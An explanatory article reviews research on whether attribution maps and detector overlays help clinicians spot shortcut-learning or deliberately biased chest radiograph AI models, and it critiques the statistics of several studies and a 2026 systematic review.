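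Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that, besides using attribution maps, the researchers transformed the radiographs with generative networks and edited some by hand. Editing an image can test a suspicion raised by a map. For example, if the map highlights a marker, researchers can paint over the marker and see whether the COVID-19 score falls.

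DeGrave and Janizek audited hundreds of models and thousands of radiographs. They could look for patterns across many maps, and they could change an image and run the model again. A doctor with one patient and one map can't do any of this. Some of the maps also highlighted medically relevant areas, so a doctor who saw one of those could have concluded the model was sound.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing a model at another hospital isn't enough to rule out shortcuts either. For example, if two hospitals use portable machines for their sickest patients, a classifier that recognises images from those machines could do well at both.

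Some shortcuts have no location for a map to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If the sharpness network can distinguish a dataset's COVID-19 images from the others, sharpness is a possible shortcut in that dataset. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 radiographs, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. A classifier that relied on sharpness might produce a reassuring map with heat on the lungs, because the lungs contain many edges.

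### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

When a map highlights a metal letter, anyone can tell that the letter isn't a symptom. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether maps also help when the viewer doesn't know what the shortcut might be. Their example is an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag.

To find out, they built models with known faults. They used radiographs of hands (to estimate a child's bone age), radiographs of knees, and photographs of dogs. In the hand images, for instance, they pasted a hospital tag onto every training image from the pre-puberty group. Other models learned from images with a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The researchers then measured how strongly a model relied on the shortcut for class j:

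S = P(model predicts j with the shortcut added | model predicted another class without it)

If a model assigns 100 images without a tag to older age groups, and adding the tag moves 90 of them to the pre-puberty group, S is 0.90. The researchers called a model spurious if S was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every shortcut and class.

They compared maps from the two kinds of model using the structural similarity index. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The "ideal map" in the table below highlights only the tag. These are the results for bone age:

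| Maps compared | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal models, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps highlight the tag when the model relies on it. But the scores in the second row are nearly as high, although the normal model ignores the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. The similarity index may exaggerate the problem, because most of the ideal map is blank and blank areas can match each other, but that affects both rows.

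The third row represents an engineer who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the fault in this situation. By their own rule of thumb, though, three of the four methods produced maps only weakly similar to the normal model's, so the maps did change. The engineer can't detect that change because she has no normal copy of the model to compare with. Even if she had one, the maps could differ for harmless reasons, as SmoothGrad's did between Arun and colleagues' two networks trained on the same radiographs. The maps also can't highlight the tag, because it isn't in her images.

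The methods struggled even more with the blurred background, which they couldn't reliably reveal even when the researchers knew to look for it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes another way to compare explanation methods and argues that some of them may detect unknown shortcuts. It also notes that there is no generally agreed way to make such comparisons. Grad-CAM wasn't among the four methods in the table, and it may raise fewer false alarms in networks that add up the terms in the Grad-CAM map to get the score.

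Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. A control group saw only the model's predictions, a comparison that few studies include.

The control group gave the spurious model a median rating of 4. People who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a median of 3, with or without the warning. So the maps may have made people more cautious, but a neutral rating wouldn't keep a faulty model out of a hospital. The only median below 3 came from people who had been warned and who saw results from TCAV. This method tests whether a model depends on a concept the user has named, such as stripes, so it can't find a shortcut that nobody has thought to name.

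Adebayo and colleagues advise a developer who already suspects a visible shortcut to choose an image that contains it and compute the map for the class it accompanies. DeGrave and colleagues did something similar with the markers. Other ways of finding shortcuts have a similar limitation. *Mask of Truth* notes that they often investigate a single type of bias and depend on knowing about it beforehand.

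### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether maps protect clinicians from a biased model. Their randomised study, published in *JAMA* in 2023, ran from April 2022 to January 2023 and recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

Each participant read up to nine descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest radiograph. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause, and a patient could have more than one. Two cases had no AI predictions, six had them, and the ninth tested advice from a hypothetical colleague. The model's predictions were reasonably accurate in three of the six AI cases and systematically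 biased in the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

The trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists three biases. Each participant met one of them:

- The model always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older.
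- It always gave a high likelihood of heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more.
- It always gave a high likelihood of COPD if the researchers had applied a filter to the radiograph.

Predictions for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model.

The maps in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* are attribution maps, because they accompany a likelihood for each diagnosis and show which parts of the radiograph the model used most. The published example for the standard model highlights part of the lung in a patient with pneumonia. For the biased model, the team trained a network to predict age and presented it to the clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. Its map highlights the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae, probably because bone density changes with age.

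The biased map therefore comes from a real network, but that network predicts something other than its label. If the team built the other two biased models in the same way, one predicted body mass index and the other detected the filter. A filter affects the whole image, so a map of the filter-detecting model might have had no specific region to highlight.

This design makes the fault unusually easy to see, at least for age. A biased pneumonia classifier used in a hospital would probably combine evidence from the lungs and the bones, which would make its map harder to interpret.

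| Condition | Change from baseline, in points (95% interval) | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline) | – | 73.0% (68.3% to 77.8%) |
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | about 76% |
| Standard model, prediction and map | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | about 77% |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | about 62% |
| Biased model, prediction and map | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) | about 64% |

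Accuracy here is the share of all participants' judgements that were correct. Each case required three judgements, one for each diagnosis, and only one of the diagnoses was biased. If that diagnosis accounted for the whole loss, accuracy on it fell by about 34 points.

With the biased model, clinicians who saw the map were 2.3 points more accurate than those who saw only the prediction, though the interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. A moderate benefit is therefore possible, but a full recovery of accuracy is very unlikely. Clinicians who recognised the fault and ignored the prediction should have returned to their unaided accuracy, a gain of 11.3 points, and the top of the interval is less than two-thirds of that.

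The maps also helped about the same amount with both models, adding roughly 1.5 points when the model was sound and 2.3 when it was biased. If clinicians had been using the maps to catch bad reasoning, the benefit should have been much larger with the biased model.

The result contradicted the researchers' hypothesis that the maps would help clinicians recover part of their accuracy. It is also awkward for regulators. US Food and Drug Administration guidance encourages developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it, and these clinicians had a chance to do that.

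Jabbour explains that a clinician has to understand both the model's explanation and what it communicates. For the age model, she would have to notice the colour on the bones, remember that pneumonia is in the lungs, and conclude that the percentage beside the image gives her little information about this patient. She would still have to make the diagnosis, because an 80-year-old whose pneumonia score is poorly founded may have pneumonia anyway.

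Many participants may not have been looking for a fault. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of them didn't know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Training might help, but in Adebayo and colleagues' study, participants who were warned rated the faulty model no lower with SmoothGrad maps than those who weren't. Radiologists might also do better than these clinicians, who mostly treated patients rather than interpreting images all day. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*, a 2026 review, suggests that saliency maps sometimes help radiologists detect obvious failures, but warns that convincing maps can increase automation bias.

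The result doesn't apply to detectors. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians a score for the whole patient and a picture of the evidence behind it, and the picture didn't help them notice when the model was wrong. A detector would have marked a patch of lung as pneumonia, and the clinicians could have checked whether that patch was abnormal without considering the model's reasons. They might still have accepted a false mark, as readers sometimes do. But the study didn't test detector marks, so it doesn't measure how often that would happen or show that outlines and boxes are useless against errors.

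### Whether real errors come with strange maps

Jabbour and colleagues arranged for their biased models to have suspicious maps. In ordinary use, a wrong prediction may come with a map that looks perfectly sensible. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of explanations for chest radiographs, has useful names for the possible combinations. Three radiologists judged the AI's advice and its explanations, and the researchers sorted the cases accordingly:

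| | Advice is wrong | Advice is right |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation scores low | Revealing | Confusing |
| Explanation scores high | Misleading | Convincing |

A map can warn that a model is wrong only if maps usually reveal the error when the model is wrong and look convincing when it is right. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether this holds for two chest radiograph classifiers, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer. They trained both on radiographs from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in the United States, then tested them on radiographs of other NIH patients, patients from Stanford, and patients from two hospitals in Hanoi, which they counted as one site.

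Chapagai and colleagues count each combination of a radiograph and a possible finding as one decision, which gives 303,768 decisions per model. They call each finding a model reports a flag. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the model and site, so a way to spot the wrong ones would be valuable.

Nobody could judge that many maps by eye, so the researchers calculated a number for each one. Anatomical enrichment compares how much of the heat is inside the chest with how much of the image the chest covers:

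E = (share of heat inside the chest) / (share of image covered by the chest)

E is the share of the heat that falls inside the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest covers. If the chest covers half the image and contains 80% of the heat, E is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Heat spread evenly over the image gives 1, and heat concentrated on a marker in the corner gives a value near 0. Dividing by the chest's share of the image corrects for differences in how hospitals frame the chest. A program outlined the lungs and heart and drew the chest region around them.

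E was typically about 1.6 for both the DenseNet's correct and incorrect flags, and it was below 1 for fewer than 3% of all flags. So the model's errors rarely came with heat mostly outside the chest. This isn't surprising, because the evidence for a false nodule can be in the lung. If a rib crossing a blood vessel looks like a nodule, a faithful map will be red there, and it would be misleading even though the attribution method worked correctly.

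Chapagai and colleagues then compared how well E and the model's own confidence separate right flags from wrong ones. They measured confidence as the distance between the model's score and the threshold for reporting the finding. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. The last column shows the result of adding E to an error detector that already used the model's confidence and how much the model's score changed when the image was mirrored.

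| Model and site | AUC of enrichment | AUC of confidence | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet, Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.524 | 0.660 | 0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.536 | 0.656 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.522 | 0.681 | +0.002 |

A model's confidence is only a modest guide to its errors, but it was a better guide than enrichment in every comparison. For an error detector calibrated at the NIH, as a developer would calibrate it before selling the software, the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 from adding enrichment. When the researchers recalibrated the detector at each site, enrichment improved the detection of missed findings at some sites, by up to 0.052, but still gave no clear improvement for flags.

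For a network with global average pooling, like the DenseNet, the map only shows how the evidence in the score is distributed across the image, which partly explains the failure. But enrichment measures where the evidence is, not how much there is, and for flags it was almost unrelated to confidence. It therefore added information, but that information had little to do with whether the flag was right.

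Adding enrichment made the DenseNet's error detector worse in Hanoi because the detector had learned the relationship between enrichment and accuracy at the NIH, and that relationship was reversed in Hanoi. At the NIH, flags with more heat in the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong once confidence was taken into account, but in Hanoi they were more likely to be right. Two other attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, shifted in the same direction, so the shift was not unique to Grad-CAM.

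The mix of findings probably explains much of the reversal. At the NIH, flags for an enlarged heart had a typical enrichment of 1.94, and flags for infiltration 1.44. If a hospital's heart flags are mostly right and its infiltration flags mostly wrong, high enrichment will seem to indicate a correct flag. At a hospital where the heart flags are mostly wrong, it will seem to indicate an error, even though the maps look the same. Within a single finding, enrichment was close to useless at both sites. The NIH labels, which a program extracted from written reports, also contain mistakes, so some of the "wrong" flags there may have been right.

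Enrichment is a crude measure because it counts heat on the wrong lung as much as heat on the correct one. A chest tube also lies inside the chest, so a model that relied on tubes could score well. A radiologist might notice either problem, but Chapagai and colleagues included no human readers in their study and say they can't tell how radiologists would use the maps at a new hospital.

Their localisation results suggest that checking the maps more closely could also lead doctors to reject correct findings. On 520 findings from Stanford, the hottest point of the DenseNet's Grad-CAM map was inside the experts' outline 57.5% of the time (95% interval 52.9% to 61.9%), and the transformer's was inside 38.1% of the time (33.6% to 42.5%). Radiologists' marks for the same findings were inside the outline 88.8% of the time (86.2% to 91.5%). Among all the outlined Stanford findings that the DenseNet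 had correctly flagged, Grad-CAM's hottest point was inside the outline 68.7% of the time. A doctor who treated a misplaced hot spot as a sign of error would therefore reject nearly a third of these correct flags.

The most serious failure at a new hospital wouldn't have produced a suspicious map. With the threshold set at the NIH, the DenseNet's sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42.4% to 0.8% at Stanford, where it found about one case in 121. If software shows maps only for the findings it reports, a doctor would have seen no map for the other 120. The model still ranked patients with oedema above others fairly well, so the main problem was the threshold, which the hospital could have corrected with a sample of its own labelled images.

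Chapagai and colleagues recommend using confidence to monitor a model instead. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of the DenseNet's flags cut the share that were wrong from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment cut it only to 50.3%.

Software can also hide predictions that are likely to do harm. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, comparing no AI, all of the AI's predictions, and only some of them. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, possibly because clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that the patient was healthy. Unlike attribution maps, this safeguard doesn't require doctors to interpret the model's reasoning from coloured areas of an image.

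### What a detector's mark can and can't reveal

An output overlay can't expose a shortcut either, because it shows what the detector found but not why. A pneumonia detector that had learned to raise its confidence when a patient's bones look old would still draw its outline on the lung. Similarly, a detector that relied on chest tubes could still mark the right place.

As with the wrist and aneurysm tools, though, the doctor can check the marked place directly. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, by contrast, the map showed clinicians that the model had used the wrong evidence, but even those who understood this still didn't know whether the patient had pneumonia.

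Checking the marked area works only if the doctor can see the abnormality herself. This is hardest with faint nodules and small fractures, where she most needs help.

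## Explanations drawn by researchers, and reviews that pool the two kinds

Researchers who want to measure how often doctors accept false marks can get those marks most easily by drawing them. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues did this in their mammography pilot, and others have done it with chest radiographs. Researchers can learn a good deal about doctors this way, but very little about software.

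### 220 physicians and an AI that didn't exist

In 2022, a team led from Johns Hopkins University showed 220 US physicians eight chest radiographs with advice from "ChestAId", a fictitious deep-learning tool described as about as good as an expert. A panel of radiologists had chosen the radiographs and written the advice for earlier work by Susanne Gaube's group. Three radiologists on the Johns Hopkins team made the explanations. *Radiology* published the results in 2024.

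The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, and most were still in training. The team randomly gave each of them one of two kinds of explanation:

- A "local" explanation was a box on the patient's radiograph, around the region that had supposedly informed the advice.
- A "global" explanation was a typical radiograph of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found the two images similar.

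The team describes the boxes as marking "anomalous or important regions", which does not distinguish between the two kinds of heatmap. The boxes in this experiment were neither kind, because no model had analyzed the images.

The researchers also set how often the advice was correct. Each doctor was due to get correct advice on six radiographs and wrong advice on two, chosen at random, so every radiograph appeared with correct advice for some doctors and wrong advice for others. ChestAId's stated confidence was a random number from 65% to 94%, and the radiologists drew tighter boxes when this number was 80% or more.

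| Advice | Explanation | Correct diagnoses | Average time spent on advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Box | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 19.0 seconds |
| Correct | Typical example | 617 of 723 (85.3%) | 22.7 seconds |
| Wrong | Box | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 19.6 seconds |
| Wrong | Typical example | 62 of 238 (26.1%) | 23.5 seconds |

Accuracy depended far more on whether the advice was correct than on how it was explained. Wrong advice cut accuracy by 69 points with boxes and by 59 points with examples. Unlike in the mammography pilot, the same radiographs appeared with both correct and wrong advice, so the difficulty of the images can't explain the difference.

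When the advice was correct, doctors who saw boxes did 7.5 points better than those who saw examples. The largest gain was for a broken rib, which 64% diagnosed correctly with a box and 46% with an example. Much of the benefit may have come from knowing the location, as with a detector, because another patient's X-ray doesn't show which rib to look at.

With wrong advice, doctors did 2.5 points worse with boxes than with examples, which could easily be chance. The published standard errors, about 1 point for each figure, make the comparison look more precise than it was. The team seems to have calculated them from all 1,735 readings in the study, not from the 191 and 238 readings with wrong advice. Those smaller numbers give standard errors of about 3 points, and a 95% interval for the difference that runs from 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better. (This rough calculation ignores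 the fact that the same doctor often contributed more than one reading.)

Whether doctors did better with boxes or examples varied by case. When the advice reported pneumonia on a normal radiograph, six of 28 doctors shown a box got the diagnosis right, compared with 11 of 28 shown an example. When it reported a nodule instead of the broken rib, six of 27 doctors shown a box got it right, compared with two of 31 shown an example.

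### Agreeing faster

Boxes also sped up doctors' agreement with both correct and wrong advice, as shown by higher scores for what the team calls "simple trust". This is roughly how closely a doctor's diagnosis matched the advice, divided by the time the doctor spent considering it, so full agreement after 20 seconds would score 5 percentage points per second. The team warns that such marks could make doctors rely too much on AI when it is wrong.

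The warning is reasonable, but this measure is weak evidence for it. A box takes less time to look at than a second radiograph, so the score could rise even if doctors didn't trust the advice more. The doctors had also opened the patient's radiograph before they saw the advice, so some who agreed quickly may have already reached the same conclusion. The accuracy figures, which don't depend on speed, don't establish whether boxes led to more mistakes.

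The doctors' ratings of the advice's usefulness and their confidence in their own diagnoses did not differ clearly between the two kinds of explanation, so a survey of their opinions alone would have missed the 7.5-point difference in accuracy.

Every doctor saw one kind of explanation or the other, so the experiment can't show whether boxes helped or examples hindered. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compares explained with unexplained advice. Explanations improved decisions when the advice was correct, and the physicians who benefited weren't specialists in the task.

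It matters that the advice was correct, because if a mark simply makes advice more persuasive, it will raise accuracy when the advice is correct and lower it when the advice is wrong. Whether doctors gain overall then depends on how often the AI is right. Taken at face value, the Johns Hopkins figures put accuracy with boxes 7.5 points above accuracy with examples when the advice was correct and 2.5 points below when it was wrong, so boxes would give higher overall accuracy for any AI that is right more than 25% of the time. If the true loss were 11 points, the AI would have to be right about 60% of the time.

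### What a drawn mark can test

Researchers who draw the marks themselves can compare right and wrong answers on the same radiograph, which is hard to do with a real model because it normally gives one answer for each image. They could also draw an accurate mark and a misplaced one for the same lesion, to see whether an accurate location persuades doctors.

The Johns Hopkins team came close to doing this by varying how tightly the boxes fitted, but it changed the stated confidence at the same time. With correct advice, radiologists did better with boxes than with examples only when the stated confidence was low, and the other doctors did so only when it was high. The study can't show whether the doctors were responding to the percentage, the fit of the box or both.

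This kind of experiment can't show how well a real Grad-CAM map would work. A radiologist who knows the diagnosis can put the box on the abnormality, whereas the hottest point of a real Grad-CAM map often misses it. Doctors might follow an inaccurate map less often, or waste time on the wrong part of the lung.

Drawn marks can't replace a real detector's output either. The three radiologists had to decide what a wrong box should look like, but a real detector makes its own kinds of mistakes. Some are obvious, such as a box around a metal letter, and others would fool a specialist.

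Another problem is that the confidence figures were random. A high percentage and a tight box were as likely to accompany wrong advice as correct advice, so doctors couldn't have used either to catch an error. A real model's confidence is at least a modest guide to its mistakes. The experiment therefore shows how doctors react to explanations that don't help them detect errors, but it doesn't show whether a real model's explanations would help.

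### How a review sorted 51 studies

In May 2026, Ud Din and colleagues published the systematic review that linked attribution methods to better opinions more often than to better decisions. They screened 5,687 records and kept 51 studies. Each study had to be peer-reviewed primary research in English that used medical images, at least one AI technique and at least one "explainability method", and clinicians had to help evaluate the explanation. These criteria allow the output of a detector or segmenter to count as an explanation, and they don't require a comparison arm in which clinicians see only the prediction.

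Ud Din and colleagues left the mammography pilot out of the 51 because its heatmaps were designed by hand, but they still cite it to support their argument about over-reliance. They cite neither the Johns Hopkins experiment nor the one by Gaube and colleagues.

The review places 37 of the 51 studies in an "attribution-based" category, which it defines as methods that assign importance to parts of the input. That definition fits attribution maps well, but the review also describes these methods as producing heatmaps, saliency maps or overlays of feature importance, and a segmentation network can produce a heatmap too. The review ends up discussing at least two studies of segmentation output as evidence about attribution.

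One of them is *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020). During the first wave of the pandemic, the researchers showed emergency physicians in Southern California each chest radiograph beside a heatmap of the probability of pneumonia at every pixel. The review calls these Grad-CAM heatmaps, but the paper's methods section briefly states that they came from semantic segmentation.

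In *Augmenting Interpretation of Chest Radiographs With Deep Learning Probability Maps*, Hurt, Yen and colleagues (2020) chose segmentation partly to avoid attribution maps. They write that saliency maps are often unreliable and may highlight parts of the image unrelated to the diagnosis. They trained a U-Net on 22,000 radiographs, using boxes that radiologists had drawn around pneumonia. Because the corners of a box often stick out beyond the lung, they replaced each box with an ellipse of the same width and height. On 860 other radiographs with pneumonia, the average Dice score against the ellipses was 0.603.

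The network gave a medium or high probability only to areas inside the chest. Hurt and colleagues contrast this with classifiers that rely on irrelevant cues. But the position of the colour in any output overlay doesn't show which cues the network used.

The review also overstates what the study found. It reports that the physicians did not change their diagnoses and presents this as real-world evidence to weigh against more positive experiments. But Carlile and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't measure diagnostic accuracy. They surveyed physicians about 202 radiographs, and in 41 cases (20%) the physician said the overlay had contributed to a decision. Six of those responses mentioned the final diagnosis and 12 mentioned the treatment plan. Several physicians said the software had led them to order COVID-19 tests that came back positive.

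These are physicians' own impressions, and physicians who disliked or loved the tool may have been more willing to answer. Carlile and colleagues describe the work as a source of hypotheses. The study can't establish whether the heatmap changed diagnoses. The review nevertheless rates it at low risk of bias.

The other misplaced study is *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024), which the review lists under gradient-based saliency maps. Its tumour marks are output overlays, because they came from a U-Net that located the tumours, while a separate convolutional network classified the images as healthy, benign or malignant.

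The confusion is understandable, because the researchers call the tumour's location an explanation. *An Architecture to Support Graduated Levels of Trust for Cancer Diagnosis*, which describes the underlying system, counts both the bare label and tumour localisation among its four "levels of explainability".

Rezaeian and colleagues asked 28 clinicians to diagnose ten breast images at each of five stages. The clinicians worked unaided first, then saw the AI's label, then probabilities, then the tumour's location as well, and finally areas of low and high confidence marked around the tumour. Unusually, the study compared an overlay with the same prediction shown without it. According to the review, accuracy was lower with the location marks than with the label alone. But the clinicians all went through the stages in the same order, so tiredness could explain some of the decline.

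### What the misplaced studies do to the conclusion

The review concludes that attribution methods improve clinicians' opinions of AI but rarely improve diagnosis or safety. On diagnosis, it gives the most weight to four studies that it rates as more rigorous. Two are the studies with segmentation output. The others are Jin and colleagues' glioma study and a 2023 study in which Natali and colleagues gave 16 orthopaedists AI predictions with and without colour-coded maps.

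| Study | Method, according to the review | Type of display |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | SmoothGrad | Attribution map |
| Natali and colleagues | Grad-CAM | Attribution map |
| Rezaeian and colleagues | Saliency map | Output overlay from a U-Net |
| Carlile and colleagues | Grad-CAM | Output overlay from a U-Net |

Two of the four therefore provide no evidence about attribution maps. The review's conclusion on diagnosis may still be right, because Jin and Natali both found no clear benefit from adding a map to a prediction. The retinopathy study by Sayres and colleagues and Jabbour's experiment with biased models also support it, though the review cites neither.

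The review's claim about safety is less well supported. It suggests that attribution maps may worsen over-reliance on wrong predictions, and cites two studies. One is Rezaeian and colleagues' study of U-Net marks. In the other, ten clinicians followed 86% of the AI's predictions, but they did so with every format of explanation, so the result isn't specific to attribution maps.

The review also includes segmentation among its "concept-based" explanations. One study in that category tested software for fetal ultrasound, and clinicians found its segmentation explanations useful in 72.4% of cases. The software may well have used the outlined anatomy to reach its conclusion, in which case the outline would explain part of the calculation, but it would still be an output that a clinician could check against the scan. If it is treated as an output, a clinically useful segmentation counts in favour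 of concept-based explanations even though disappointing ones count against attribution maps.

The review reaches its most optimistic conclusions about explanations based on examples. Its strongest evidence is a study of 118 people. The review acknowledges that they were not experts, although its own rule required clinicians. The Johns Hopkins experiment directly compared a mark with a typical example, and the mark did better when the advice was correct. This doesn't refute the review, because an expert had drawn the mark, and a Grad-CAM map might have done worse than the example. It does suggest that comparisons between types of explanation depend on the quality of the particular marks and examples.

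### The arithmetic of pooling

An invented example shows what goes wrong when a review combines the two kinds. Suppose three studies test detectors and find that readers gain 6 points over unaided reading. Two more studies test attribution maps and find a gain of 1 point over the prediction alone. The average gain is

(3 × 6 + 2 × 1) / 5 = 4 points

No study found the average gain of 4 points, which is too low for the detectors and four times the gain from the maps. The average also depends on the mix of studies. One detector study and four attribution studies with the same results would have averaged 2 points.

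A careful reviewer might notice the difference between 6 and 1 points and ask why, but the choice of comparator can hide it. Suppose the two attribution studies also had an unaided arm, and the prediction alone added 5 points over unaided reading. If the reviewer records the gain over unaided reading for every study, all five gains are 6 points. A reader could then conclude that heatmaps of any kind add 6 points, even though the attribution maps add only 1 point beyond the prediction alone.

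Ud Din and colleagues counted how many studies reported a positive effect, because the studies differed too much to average. This doesn't avoid the problem, since all five of the invented studies would count as positive, whether the gain was 6 points or 1.

By the review's count, 23 of the 34 studies that explicitly measured diagnostic decisions reported a positive effect (68%), as did 24 of 33 for trust (73%). These counts cover all types of explanation and are too similar to support the contrast between opinions and decisions, which comes from giving more weight to the better studies. For decisions, the review also accepted either "no XAI" (no explainable AI) or "no AI" as the baseline, so a study could count as positive because the prediction helped. It cites Jin and colleagues' study as an example of a positive effect, using the full improvement over unaided reading, but reports a few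 paragraphs later that the improvement added by the map was not statistically significant.
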